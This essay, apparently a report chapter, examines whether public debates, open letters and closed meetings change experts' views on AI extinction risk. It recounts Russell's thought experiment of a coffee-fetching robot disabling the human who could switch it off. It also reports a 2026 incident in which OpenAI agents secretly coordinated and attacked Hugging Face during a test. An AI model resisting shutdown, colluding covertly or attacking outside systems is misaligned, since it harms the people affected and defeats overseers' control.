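A public debate may persuade the debaters, the audience, or neither. Nobody has run a public version of FRI's eight-week project. The closest equivalent for debaters is a 2019 exchange in which several leading AI researchers argued in writing and in public. Evidence on audiences includes a much-quoted vote from 2023 and a better survey from 2026.

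### LeCun, Russell and Bengio on Facebook

On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that AI has no survival instinct or urge to control others because it never had to evolve. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others replied in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

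Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. A robot that maximizes its reward will press the button, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

In an invented version with numbers, the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it delivers. Leaving the human alone is therefore worth 0.99, while pressing the button removes the risk and is worth 1, so the robot presses it. If the designers subtract 0.5 from the reward for pressing, that option is worth 0.5 and the robot leaves the human alone.

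LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards like that penalty. But designers must think of the button before they can penalize pressing it. A robot that loses reward for pressing the button might instead lock the human out of the room and again earn a reward of 1. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute objected in the thread that there are too many such caveats to write each one into a machine's objective.

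LeCun also replied that the robot would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could keep a way to add new terms to its objective, much as education and laws shape what people want. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine with similar computing power, built only to stop the first, would defeat it.

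Zador doubted that switching off humans would be the robot's best plan, because humans might retaliate. In the numerical example, the robot leaves the human alone if the risk of being stopped by retaliation is more than 1%. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it. That was true, but it didn't answer Zador's question about whether real machines would face such a problem.

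### What the debaters conceded

LeCun had already granted part of Russell's claim in his reply about the delivered coffee, because an instinct that disappears after the delivery must exist before it. He later said that drives of this kind are much weaker than built-in ones. Near the end, he suggested they might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear.

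Zador agreed that value alignment was important and unsolved, though he still thought talk of killer robots distracted from much more serious issues. Russell conceded the least, while Bengio granted LeCun that people have more control over machines than over each other because they can design a machine's goals.

To show that people correct bad objectives, LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his own employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since Facebook had noticed the side effects and acted on them. The example weakens both positions. It makes it hard to maintain that nobody would give a powerful system a bad objective, but it also shows that people found the mistake and fixed it.

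By then the debate had mostly moved from whether machines would want power to a much better question. LeCun said they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio's last comment was that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react. Nothing anyone could observe in 2019 would have settled their disagreement. LeCun complained that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they didn't have even the beginnings of a design for such a system.

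Bengio deserves some of the credit for getting them that far. He asked LeCun to answer Russell directly, then summarized everyone's position so that the others could correct him. LeCun, for example, wanted his defensive machines compared to police rather than an army. The thread could easily have stayed a quarrel, since LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*, and Russell likened Zador's objection to denying that two and two make four.

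None of the debaters announced a change of mind. But the thread is useful evidence about Bengio's later change of mind, because it records what he thought in 2019. He already believed that machines with bad objectives could do great harm and that it was not too early to work on the problem, but he thought that machines powerful enough to be a serious worry were "not for tomorrow". This fits his statements since 2023 that ChatGPT changed his sense of how soon such machines would come. He may have understated his worries in 2019, since he was trying to keep the peace among colleagues.

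A cruder version of the argument also reached people who never read the thread. On 10 October 2019, The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* presented it as a debate about whether AI would "rise up and murder us all". Bengio had written in the thread that he and LeCun were trying to get away from the media's Terminator scenarios.

LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook again in October 2023. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, the argument began when LeCun asked experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up. He seems to have thought many skeptics were keeping quiet, as Russell had thought in 2015 that many worried researchers were. Unlike a closed meeting, a public post can bring out silent allies the writer has never met.

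### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debate of 22 June 2023 filled Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Each debater had a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements followed.

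That timetable comes from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), an account by a viewer who admitted he was heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark. He thought the moderator was fair and that nobody blundered.

The motion didn't specify a date or a probability, so someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction this century could reasonably have voted either way. LeCun and Mitchell also rejected it for conflicting reasons, so we can't tell which of them someone who voted against it believed. LeCun thought that machines smarter than people were possible and that their designers would keep them under control. Mitchell thought such machines were not possible in the foreseeable future and that worrying about them distracted from the harms AI does now.

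Speech is also easier to misunderstand than writing. Von Wendt wrote that Bengio had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop. If a careful viewer on Bengio's side could make that mistake, some people in the hall probably did too.

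A stage debate gives the debaters little reason to concede anything. The organizers invite them to defend a position in front of an audience. In Tetlock's experiment, people who had already taken a stand thought least flexibly under that condition. Debates also reward tactics that have nothing to do with who is right. For example, von Wendt suggested pairing Bengio next time with someone more extreme, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, so that Bengio would look moderate. He suspected that Mitchell had accidentally done the same for LeCun.

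### Whether the audience moved

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers asked for second votes by email. An early result showed 61% agreement, which the organizers later corrected to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing and names LeCun and Mitchell's team as the winner, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a 4% gain. Rounding could explain the difference, since percentages that round to 67 and 64 can be 2 to 4 points apart.

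Whether a 3-point fall means anything depends on how many people voted and whether they were the same people both times. Von Wendt noted that the number of replies was unknown, so suppose that there were 1,000 votes each time. If two separate groups of 1,000 had voted, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the variation due to chance, would be

√(0.67 × 0.33/1000 + 0.64 × 0.36/1000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

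If the same 1,000 people voted twice, only the ones who switched add any chance variation. With *s* for the share who switched and *d* for the net change, the standard error is √((*s* − *d*²)/1000). If 10% switched, that is

√((0.10 − 0.03²)/1000) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point

| Who voted | Standard error | Probability of a shift of 3 points or more by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of 1,000 | 2.1 points | 16% |
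| The same 1,000 people, 30% of whom switched | 1.7 points | 8% |
| The same 1,000 people, 10% of whom switched | 1.0 point | 0.3% |

In the last case, 65 people would have turned against the motion and 35 toward it, which would be surprising if each switcher had tossed a coin. In the first case, the shift could easily be chance. The correction matters because the early figure of 61% would have looked like a real change even with two separate groups.

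Even a shift too large to be chance would not show that LeCun and Mitchell argued better. Suppose that 670 people in an audience of 1,000 agreed with the motion at the start, and that each team persuaded 10% of the other side. The motion would lose 67 supporters and gain 33, leaving it with 636, or 64%, which is the reported result. The side that starts behind has more people to win over, so judging a debate by its swing favors that side.

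The email vote is another problem, because the two sides may have responded at different rates. If nobody had changed their mind, but 40% of the motion's opponents and only 35% of its supporters had answered the email, there would have been about 235 votes for the motion and 132 against, which is also 64% agreement. Uneven response rates could also have hidden a larger shift. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people sitting behind the stage, who are visible in the video, and found nearly a tie, but they were only a small part of the audience.

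Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change. Support could have fallen from 67% to 64% with anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience switching sides, depending on how many moved in each direction. So the vote can't show that the 92% were wrong about how open-minded they were. At least one viewer seems to have moved against the trend. He commented under von Wendt's post that he had shifted toward Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell made only points he already knew and agreed with.

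### A survey that tracked individuals

Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected the kind of data the Munk vote lacks. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions.

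*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an anonymous survey of the audience before and after the event. Of the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The table groups people by how much they said they had already heard about the subject, and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

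| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers were not noticeably less worried than the others at the start, so they weren't simply catching up. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their views, which is too few to show that such events make experts less worried. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who has heard the arguments many times is less likely to hear a new one in an hour.

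This audience was unusual in that it had come to hear about a book with that title, and its median estimate was already between 40% and 60%. The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding largely without outside interference, which probably raised the estimates. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and some respondents may have given higher answers afterwards because they thought he wanted them to. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

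Soares spoke unopposed at Harvard, while LeCun and Mitchell had as much time as Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto. This may be one reason the Harvard audience became more worried and the Toronto audience did not. If so, an unopposed speaker can move people new to the subject in whichever direction the speaker prefers.

### Experiments on answering science deniers

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, of the University of Erfurt, published a more careful test of what an opponent adds in 2019. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about vaccination and one about climate change. In the vaccination experiments, participants learned about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then heard or read a discussion in which a "science denier" attacked the vaccine. The experimenters randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

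- nobody answered the denier
- an advocate for science answered with facts, such as the vaccine's safety record
- the advocate exposed the denier's rhetorical trick, for example that no medical product can meet a demand for 100% safety
- the advocate did both

Schmid and Betsch measured participants' attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion. The denier made participants less favorable to vaccination or climate action by about 0.3 standard deviations. Either kind of answer reduced the damage by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and using both was no better than using one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that answering backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines.

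The discussion usually left people less favorable than before, even when the advocate answered. Schmid and Betsch therefore advised scientists to take part unless their refusal would get the event canceled.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television discussion and found no benefit when advocates outnumbered deniers five to one instead of appearing in equal numbers. It did help to warn viewers beforehand that giving both sides equal time can make the evidence look more evenly divided than it is.

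In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, people read invented social media arguments about vaccines or genetically modified food, and hostility hardly affected how persuasive the rebuttal was. If that carries over to debates about AI risk, a rude reply to LeCun might persuade onlookers about as well as a polite one. It could still annoy LeCun, an effect the experiments could not measure because their deniers were fictional.

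AI risk skeptics should not be equated with the deniers in these experiments, because the researchers chose subjects on which the scientific evidence is overwhelming and so knew which speaker was misleading people. Experts disagree about whether AI poses a risk of extinction. LeCun shared a Turing Award with Bengio, and Mitchell, who called worries about extinction ungrounded speculation, could see herself as the advocate for science. A warning about false balance would have been unfair to one side in Toronto, and which side depends on the answer to the question they were debating.

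The World Health Organization's European office advises people who face vaccine deniers not to give them center stage, according to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*. Organizers who applied this advice to skeptics of AI risk, or to people worried about extinction, would be deciding for the audience which side is right.

The experiments also measured only what listeners thought. Schmid and colleagues didn't recruit actual deniers, because they expected deniers to be unwilling to change their minds. So the results don't show whether arguing with a skeptic in public persuades the skeptic.

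The finding that listeners respond to a speaker whom nobody answers probably does carry over to the AI dispute, and either side can treat it as a reason to accept invitations. It matters most for students, who may have no fixed opinion yet and will not be invited to a closed conference. A public debate can also show them where each side's case is weak. The Facebook thread did this for both Russell's case and LeCun's, though that took informed opponents with time to reply more than once.

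### Prominent skeptics in 2025 and 2026

Public argument has not changed LeCun's view of AI risk. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 1 October 2026) reports that he also called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". In *Safety vs Innovation?* (February 2026), Daou described a discussion he had taken part in with LeCun and Bengio, and wrote that their disagreement made it more compelling than their agreement did. A host who thinks this way has little reason to press them to agree.

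Some public disputes never reach the question of whether AI is dangerous. When LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is itself specialized, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported. They could agree on what "general" means and still disagree about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, who are on opposite sides of the extinction question, shared a stage with Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, at the AI4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. According to Washington's *AI 4 Keynote Recap*, they argued mostly about jobs, though Hinton warned that future systems might get around their builders' safeguards.

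A debate on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, published on 17 September 2026, dealt with extinction directly and produced a small public update. Soares and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that AI could wipe out humanity. Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, and Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, argued that it wouldn't. Neither skeptic builds AI, so they resemble FRI's forecasters more than LeCun. The debate had more than 1.6 million views on YouTube within a day, according to Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir* (2026).

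The host had each guest write down a probability of extinction and put it in an envelope. Yampolskiy called extinction guaranteed if anyone builds a general superintelligence, and Soares wrote that the chance was much more than 10%. Zitron wrote zero, and McAfee wrote approximately zero.

They then discussed an event that all four accepted. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI programs that act on their own, secretly coordinated during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This was the kind of real event that FRI's skeptics had asked for in place of thought experiments. Zitron blamed the companies, not the AI, and agreed with Soares and Yampolskiy that they were behaving recklessly. When the host asked for his number again, Zitron said 1%.

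Zitron shifted his position in public less than three hours after stating it. But he explained that he meant human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not machines with a will of their own, so he may have broadened the question more than he changed his answer. His agreement with the other side also concerned the companies, which he already disliked.

McAfee conceded more of the facts, but his estimate did not change. He said that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents and that people, himself included, had underestimated AI's progress for years. He also worried that slowing down would do harm, and argued that self-driving cars could prevent at least 90% of about 40,000 road deaths a year.

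McAfee said that for him to call for regulation, an AI would have to take over Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco and run people over, with nobody able to shut it off for a week or a month. This condition is specific enough for anyone to check, and because he stated it on a public recording, people can hold him to it, though Soares and Yampolskiy could fairly object that such a warning would come very late.

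## How private agreement becomes a public statement

Andrew McAfee stated his condition on a public recording. A guest who changes her mind at a closed meeting leaves no such record, and this helps nobody outside the room until someone publishes something. The publication is often a joint statement or an account of a conversation, and the people involved have to accept the wording. It may be much milder than what they said in private, or make them look more united than they were.

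### The open letter of January 2015

An open letter circulated at the Puerto Rico conference, according to a participant's note on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). Galef (2015) announced it for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January, six days after the guests left. More than 70 researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). That is close to the number of guests, but the caption to the conference photograph does not name the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was among the first signers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported more than 4,000 signatures by 18 January, and FLI's page now shows 11,251.

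The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is conciliatory and mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Its signers hoped AI might help to end disease and poverty, and they wanted research on how to get such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Almost nobody would dispute its statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

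The signers' boldest claim was that researchers could already start on concrete problems. Michael Littman, who thought it too early to design safeguards for a future general AI, might have objected to that. But the signers meant problems in fields ranging from law and economics to computer security, so a researcher could agree and still think that nobody knew how to study superintelligence.

Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld signed, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about extinction. The photograph caption names Yudkowsky but none of the three skeptics. If they weren't in Puerto Rico, the meeting can't have persuaded them in person, and they probably signed because they already agreed with the text.

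The conference may still have helped by supplying the letter's first signatories. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, credits it with producing the research priorities that accompanied the letter. *AI Magazine* printed the letter that December under ten authors (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), who are also the first ten names on FLI's list of signers. All were AI researchers or founders of AI companies, and seven had served on the conference's scientific committee. A hesitant researcher reading the list would have seen their names long before Elon Musk's or Nick Bostrom's.

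### The harsher letter of 2023

FLI's open letter of March 2023 had a very different tone. Its signers warned of "an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators could not reliably control, and they called for an immediate pause in the most advanced work. Anthony Aguirre of FLI had attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and helped draft the new letter. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Brustein (2023) asked him what had changed. Aguirre remembered the mood at the conference as positive and collegial, and said giant companies had not yet been competing with one another.

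LeCun had signed the 2015 letter, but he and Andrew Ng argued against the 2023 letter in a public conversation, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because the 2015 letter asked for more research, while the 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to halt part of their work for at least six months.

The pause letter drew 31,810 signatures, nearly three times as many as the mild one. But ChatGPT had made AI front-page news by then, so we can't conclude that blunt wording attracts more support. Skeptics' signatures matter most for persuading other skeptics, and at least one skeptic, LeCun, signed the mild letter but not the pause letter.

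Two months later, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a one-sentence statement on extinction released by the Center for AI Safety. It was kept short because, as the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times*, a brief text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who until then had voiced their concerns only in private.

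A joint release makes it easier for people who agree privately to say so publicly, because each name appears alongside hundreds of others. Nobody has to go first, and everyone can see who else agrees. The industry leaders who signed in spring 2023 had not necessarily changed their minds, but their signatures gave colleagues and reporters a public position to hold them to. The statement was short but still controversial. LeCun had not signed it when it was released, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

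### How FLI and its guests wrote the Asilomar principles

The 2017 Asilomar conference produced a longer text, and the Future of Life Institute described how it came about:

1. Before the conference, the organizers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and listed the many views they found on how to manage it. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles.
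2. They surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They added principles, reworded others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
4. The organizers then asked all the guests how far they supported each version, and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

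The Future of Life Institute put the 23 remaining principles online for others to sign. At one count, its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signers.

The guests therefore had a good deal of influence over the wording, although FLI wrote the first draft and ran the survey. A guest could also vote for most of the principles in the survey and then decline to sign the list.

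### What a 90% threshold removes

In an invented example of how such a threshold works, 60 worried researchers and 40 skeptics meet and vote on three statements.

| Statement | Worried researchers in favor | Skeptics in favor | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could end humanity within decades | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58% | Dropped |
| Talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI does now | 6 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 40% | Dropped |
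| Precautions against a risk from AI should match the size of the risk | 57 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 93% | Kept |

The first two statements are the claims each group most wants the other to accept, and both fail. Any 11 people out of 100 can block a statement, so a small group of skeptics can keep out a claim that everyone else supports. The third statement passes because it leaves out how big the risk is.

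Several of the real principles are similar. One requires planning for risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", to be "commensurate with their expected impact". A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at one in a million can both agree to that and follow it, though the first will want a huge research program and the second almost nothing.

FLI's account of the drafting doesn't list the versions that failed, so outsiders can't check which disputed claims were dropped because of the threshold. If FLI had published the vote on every version, readers could have seen where the guests disagreed as well as where they agreed.

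Although each Asilomar principle needed support from at least nine in ten guests, the principles include the words "superintelligence" and "existential", which the 2015 letter avoided. This is weak evidence that statements containing such words had become easier to sign, because the two groups of signers were different and the principles don't address how likely the danger is.

Most guests may also have had reservations about part of the list, even though each principle had high support. If every principle had 90% support, the average guest would have withheld support from 2.3 of the 23. If those objections were independent, only about 9% of guests (0.9²³ ≈ 0.09) would have supported all 23. The real share was probably higher, because some principles must have had more than 90% support and the same people probably objected to several. But many of those who signed must have accepted a few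 principles they didn't much like.

A different conference at Asilomar, held in April 2026 on AI in nuclear and biological security, avoided this problem by not asking its guests to endorse the text. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the principles itself after more than 100 experts deliberated. Organizers who do this can publish sharper claims because no guest can be held to them, but readers learn less about what the guests believe.

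### Why Dan Weld signed

Researchers can sign a public statement and still disagree with parts of it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld said he had been "a little bit torn" about signing the Asilomar principles. He disliked the wording of many of them and thought the list failed to show that some mattered much more than others. He signed because he agreed with the spirit of the list and thought it important to move forward.

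Weld's main reservation was about the "Capability Caution" principle, which is that people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts disagree about those limits. He agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed any unjustified assumptions. But he thought it implied that AI was about to become superhuman and that people should worry about this now, which he considered a distraction.

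Taken literally, the principle implies neither. A person can refuse to assume a limit on what AI will ever do and still expect slow progress for a century. Weld objected to what readers would infer from it, and his objection was reasonable, because people usually write down a warning only when they think someone needs it.

He had the same trouble with the principle on catastrophic and existential risks. He asked, "How could I disagree?" and endorsed it, but then said it made him uneasy because it presupposed a significant chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence. He did not think people should spend much time worrying about that, but he applauded support for research on the problem and said he had nothing against what "Nick and Stuart" were discussing, apparently meaning Bostrom and Russell.

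Weld also made a point that he had wanted to raise at the conference but "never really found the right time" for. He expected AI to become superhuman at many narrow tasks long before it matched humans in general intelligence, and he thought a narrow system could do great damage if people gave it too much power. He cited an automated trading system at the firm Knight Capital that lost $440 million in 45 minutes, although it was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, which had never hurt anyone.

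A skeptic did not make one of his main points in a closed meeting, but later made it under his own name in an interview. He may have run out of time in the meeting, but his case is a counterexample to the idea that people say in private what they hold back in public.

FLI deserves credit for publishing these objections, along with interviews with 14 other people about the principles. The interview made Weld's position clear, but someone who saw only his name under the principles could easily have counted him among the people worried about superintelligence.

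### Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton

Two people who talk in private can publish an account of their conversation without getting a hundred others to agree to it. In June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected some of the signatories, including Bengio and Hinton, and felt an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood their case. He promised readers that he would talk to people with a thoughtful perspective on it and report back, and asked whom he should speak to.

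Ng began by stating publicly both his doubts and his willingness to reconsider them. If he then changed his mind, he would appear to have investigated the question rather than lost an argument. He also promised to report back, so people would notice if he said nothing.

Ng spoke to Hinton soon afterwards and posted about it on Twitter. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus on the main dangers, as climate scientists had on global warming. Hinton wanted a consensus because when experts disagree, people can pick whichever opinion suits them. They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they say or only reproduce statistical patterns. Hinton thought that predicting the next word well requires a kind of understanding, and that settling this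 question would make it easier for researchers to agree about risk.

Both men are named, but they chose to make public only an agenda for further discussion. Anything else they said to each other remains private. Neither announced a change in his estimate of the danger.

The question Ng and Hinton chose, whether chatbots understand language, may not have mattered much to their disagreement about AI risk. Ng could decide that chatbots do understand and still not see how that would lead to human extinction, and Hinton could decide that they don't and still worry about what later systems might do.

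By the end of October 2023, Ng was calling talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He and Hinton still disagreed widely when they shared a stage at the AI4 conference in August 2026. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* reports that Hinton expected AI to be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less". Ng said that people have a lifetime of context about the world and their work, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to close that gap "for many decades" (Buntz, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, 2026).

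These forecasts are a better crux than the question of whether chatbots understand, because they can later be checked against what happened. Ng also accused the leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws passed against their open-source competitors. A private talk with Hinton could do little to ease that suspicion, because Hinton does not run an AI company and distrusts the industry's lobbying himself.

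### Two rival forecasts and a shared text

In 2025 two teams published influential and conflicting accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

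Their joint text appeared that November as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations at the workshop, at a conference called The Curve and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it several times until each was satisfied that it represented their views.

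The private part was the conversations, and the published part was a list of 11 points of agreement. They agree, for example, that:

- nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend
- AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons
- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it

Some of the agreement uses conditional wording to leave a dispute open, as the Asilomar principles do. Both teams accept that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can at least as well, faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but they disagree about whether it will.

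Unlike the Asilomar principles, the text explains the disagreements as well as the agreements. Both teams think AI could match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor add that we would learn little about real jobs from such results, and that they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Readers can therefore see why a new test record would impress one team more than the other. Five people can publish this much detail more easily than 150 because they can keep editing until everyone is satisfied.

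Nobody announced that they had changed sides. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen did report later median estimates for strong AGI than they had in April. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. But they attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and didn't credit the talks with Narayanan and Kapoor.

The two teams had also argued in public. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, points readers to three debates between members of the two teams and calls their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". So the joint text can't show that private talks work better than public ones. It may have been easier to write because public debate had already forced each team to state its position clearly and answer the other's objections.

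### The Curve

Some of those conversations took place at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley where guests can choose to speak on or off the record. The first, in 2024, had 220 attendees, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). About 350 people came in 2025, and the third conference took place from 2 to 4 October 2026.

Guests attend The Curve by invitation, as they did the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings, but the organizers also admit journalists, who wear press badges. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the organizers post videos of some sessions online and hold others under the Chatham House Rule so that speakers can "go beyond their public positions". A speaker can therefore defend her official view in a recorded debate and discuss her doubts about it in a Chatham House session.

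More of the conference is now off the record. In *The Curve Bends You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the whole 2026 conference defaulted to the Chatham House Rule because AI had become such serious business in Washington and San Francisco. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, wrote that much of it operated under the rule, so he left many speakers unnamed and offered to name anyone who wanted credit.

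One of those unnamed speakers, whom Pariser calls an "AI lab leader", said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had substantially increased his concern that the laboratories would lose control. This private change of view reached the public within days. His anonymity protected him from consequences outside the conference, but it also prevents readers from asking him how worried he was before, or from noticing if he says something more reassuring to investors the following week.

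Guests who have written about the conference under their own names mostly say they came away with a clearer view of other people's positions. In the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), Sabrina Ross of Meta wrote that people who fear AI and people who are hopeful about it often start from the same facts but differ in their sense of "pace, control, and trust". Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, said his biggest update was how much the different groups still had to learn from each other. The organizers requested and published these short reflections, so they probably come from people who enjoyed the conference.

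The organizers also say their guests expect AI to be a transformative technology. The guests could therefore include skeptics who think the transformation will go well, but hardly any who think AI is mostly hype.

Mowshowitz, who is very worried about extinction, wrote that the 2024 conference had brought worried people together with "e/accs", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He thought that by 2025 the two groups had reconciled some of their differences and events had made others irrelevant. He didn't say how much reconciliation and events had each contributed, and nobody surveyed the guests before and after. But the lab leader gave the attack on Hugging Face as his reason, and he would have known about the attack without going to Berkeley.

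## What closed meetings cost in transparency, legitimacy and reach

Confidentiality protects the people at a meeting, but its drawbacks fall mostly on people outside it, who can't question the guests or influence what the meeting produces. Several critics of the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI compare it with a 1975 meeting at the same conference center, where biologists met to decide how to handle the dangers of their own research.

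### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a tumor-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in the human gut. According to *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), a younger researcher, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg in June 1971 and urged him not to, and months later Berg agreed to postpone the experiment. In 1974 Berg and other leading scientists called for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research until they understood the hazards better.

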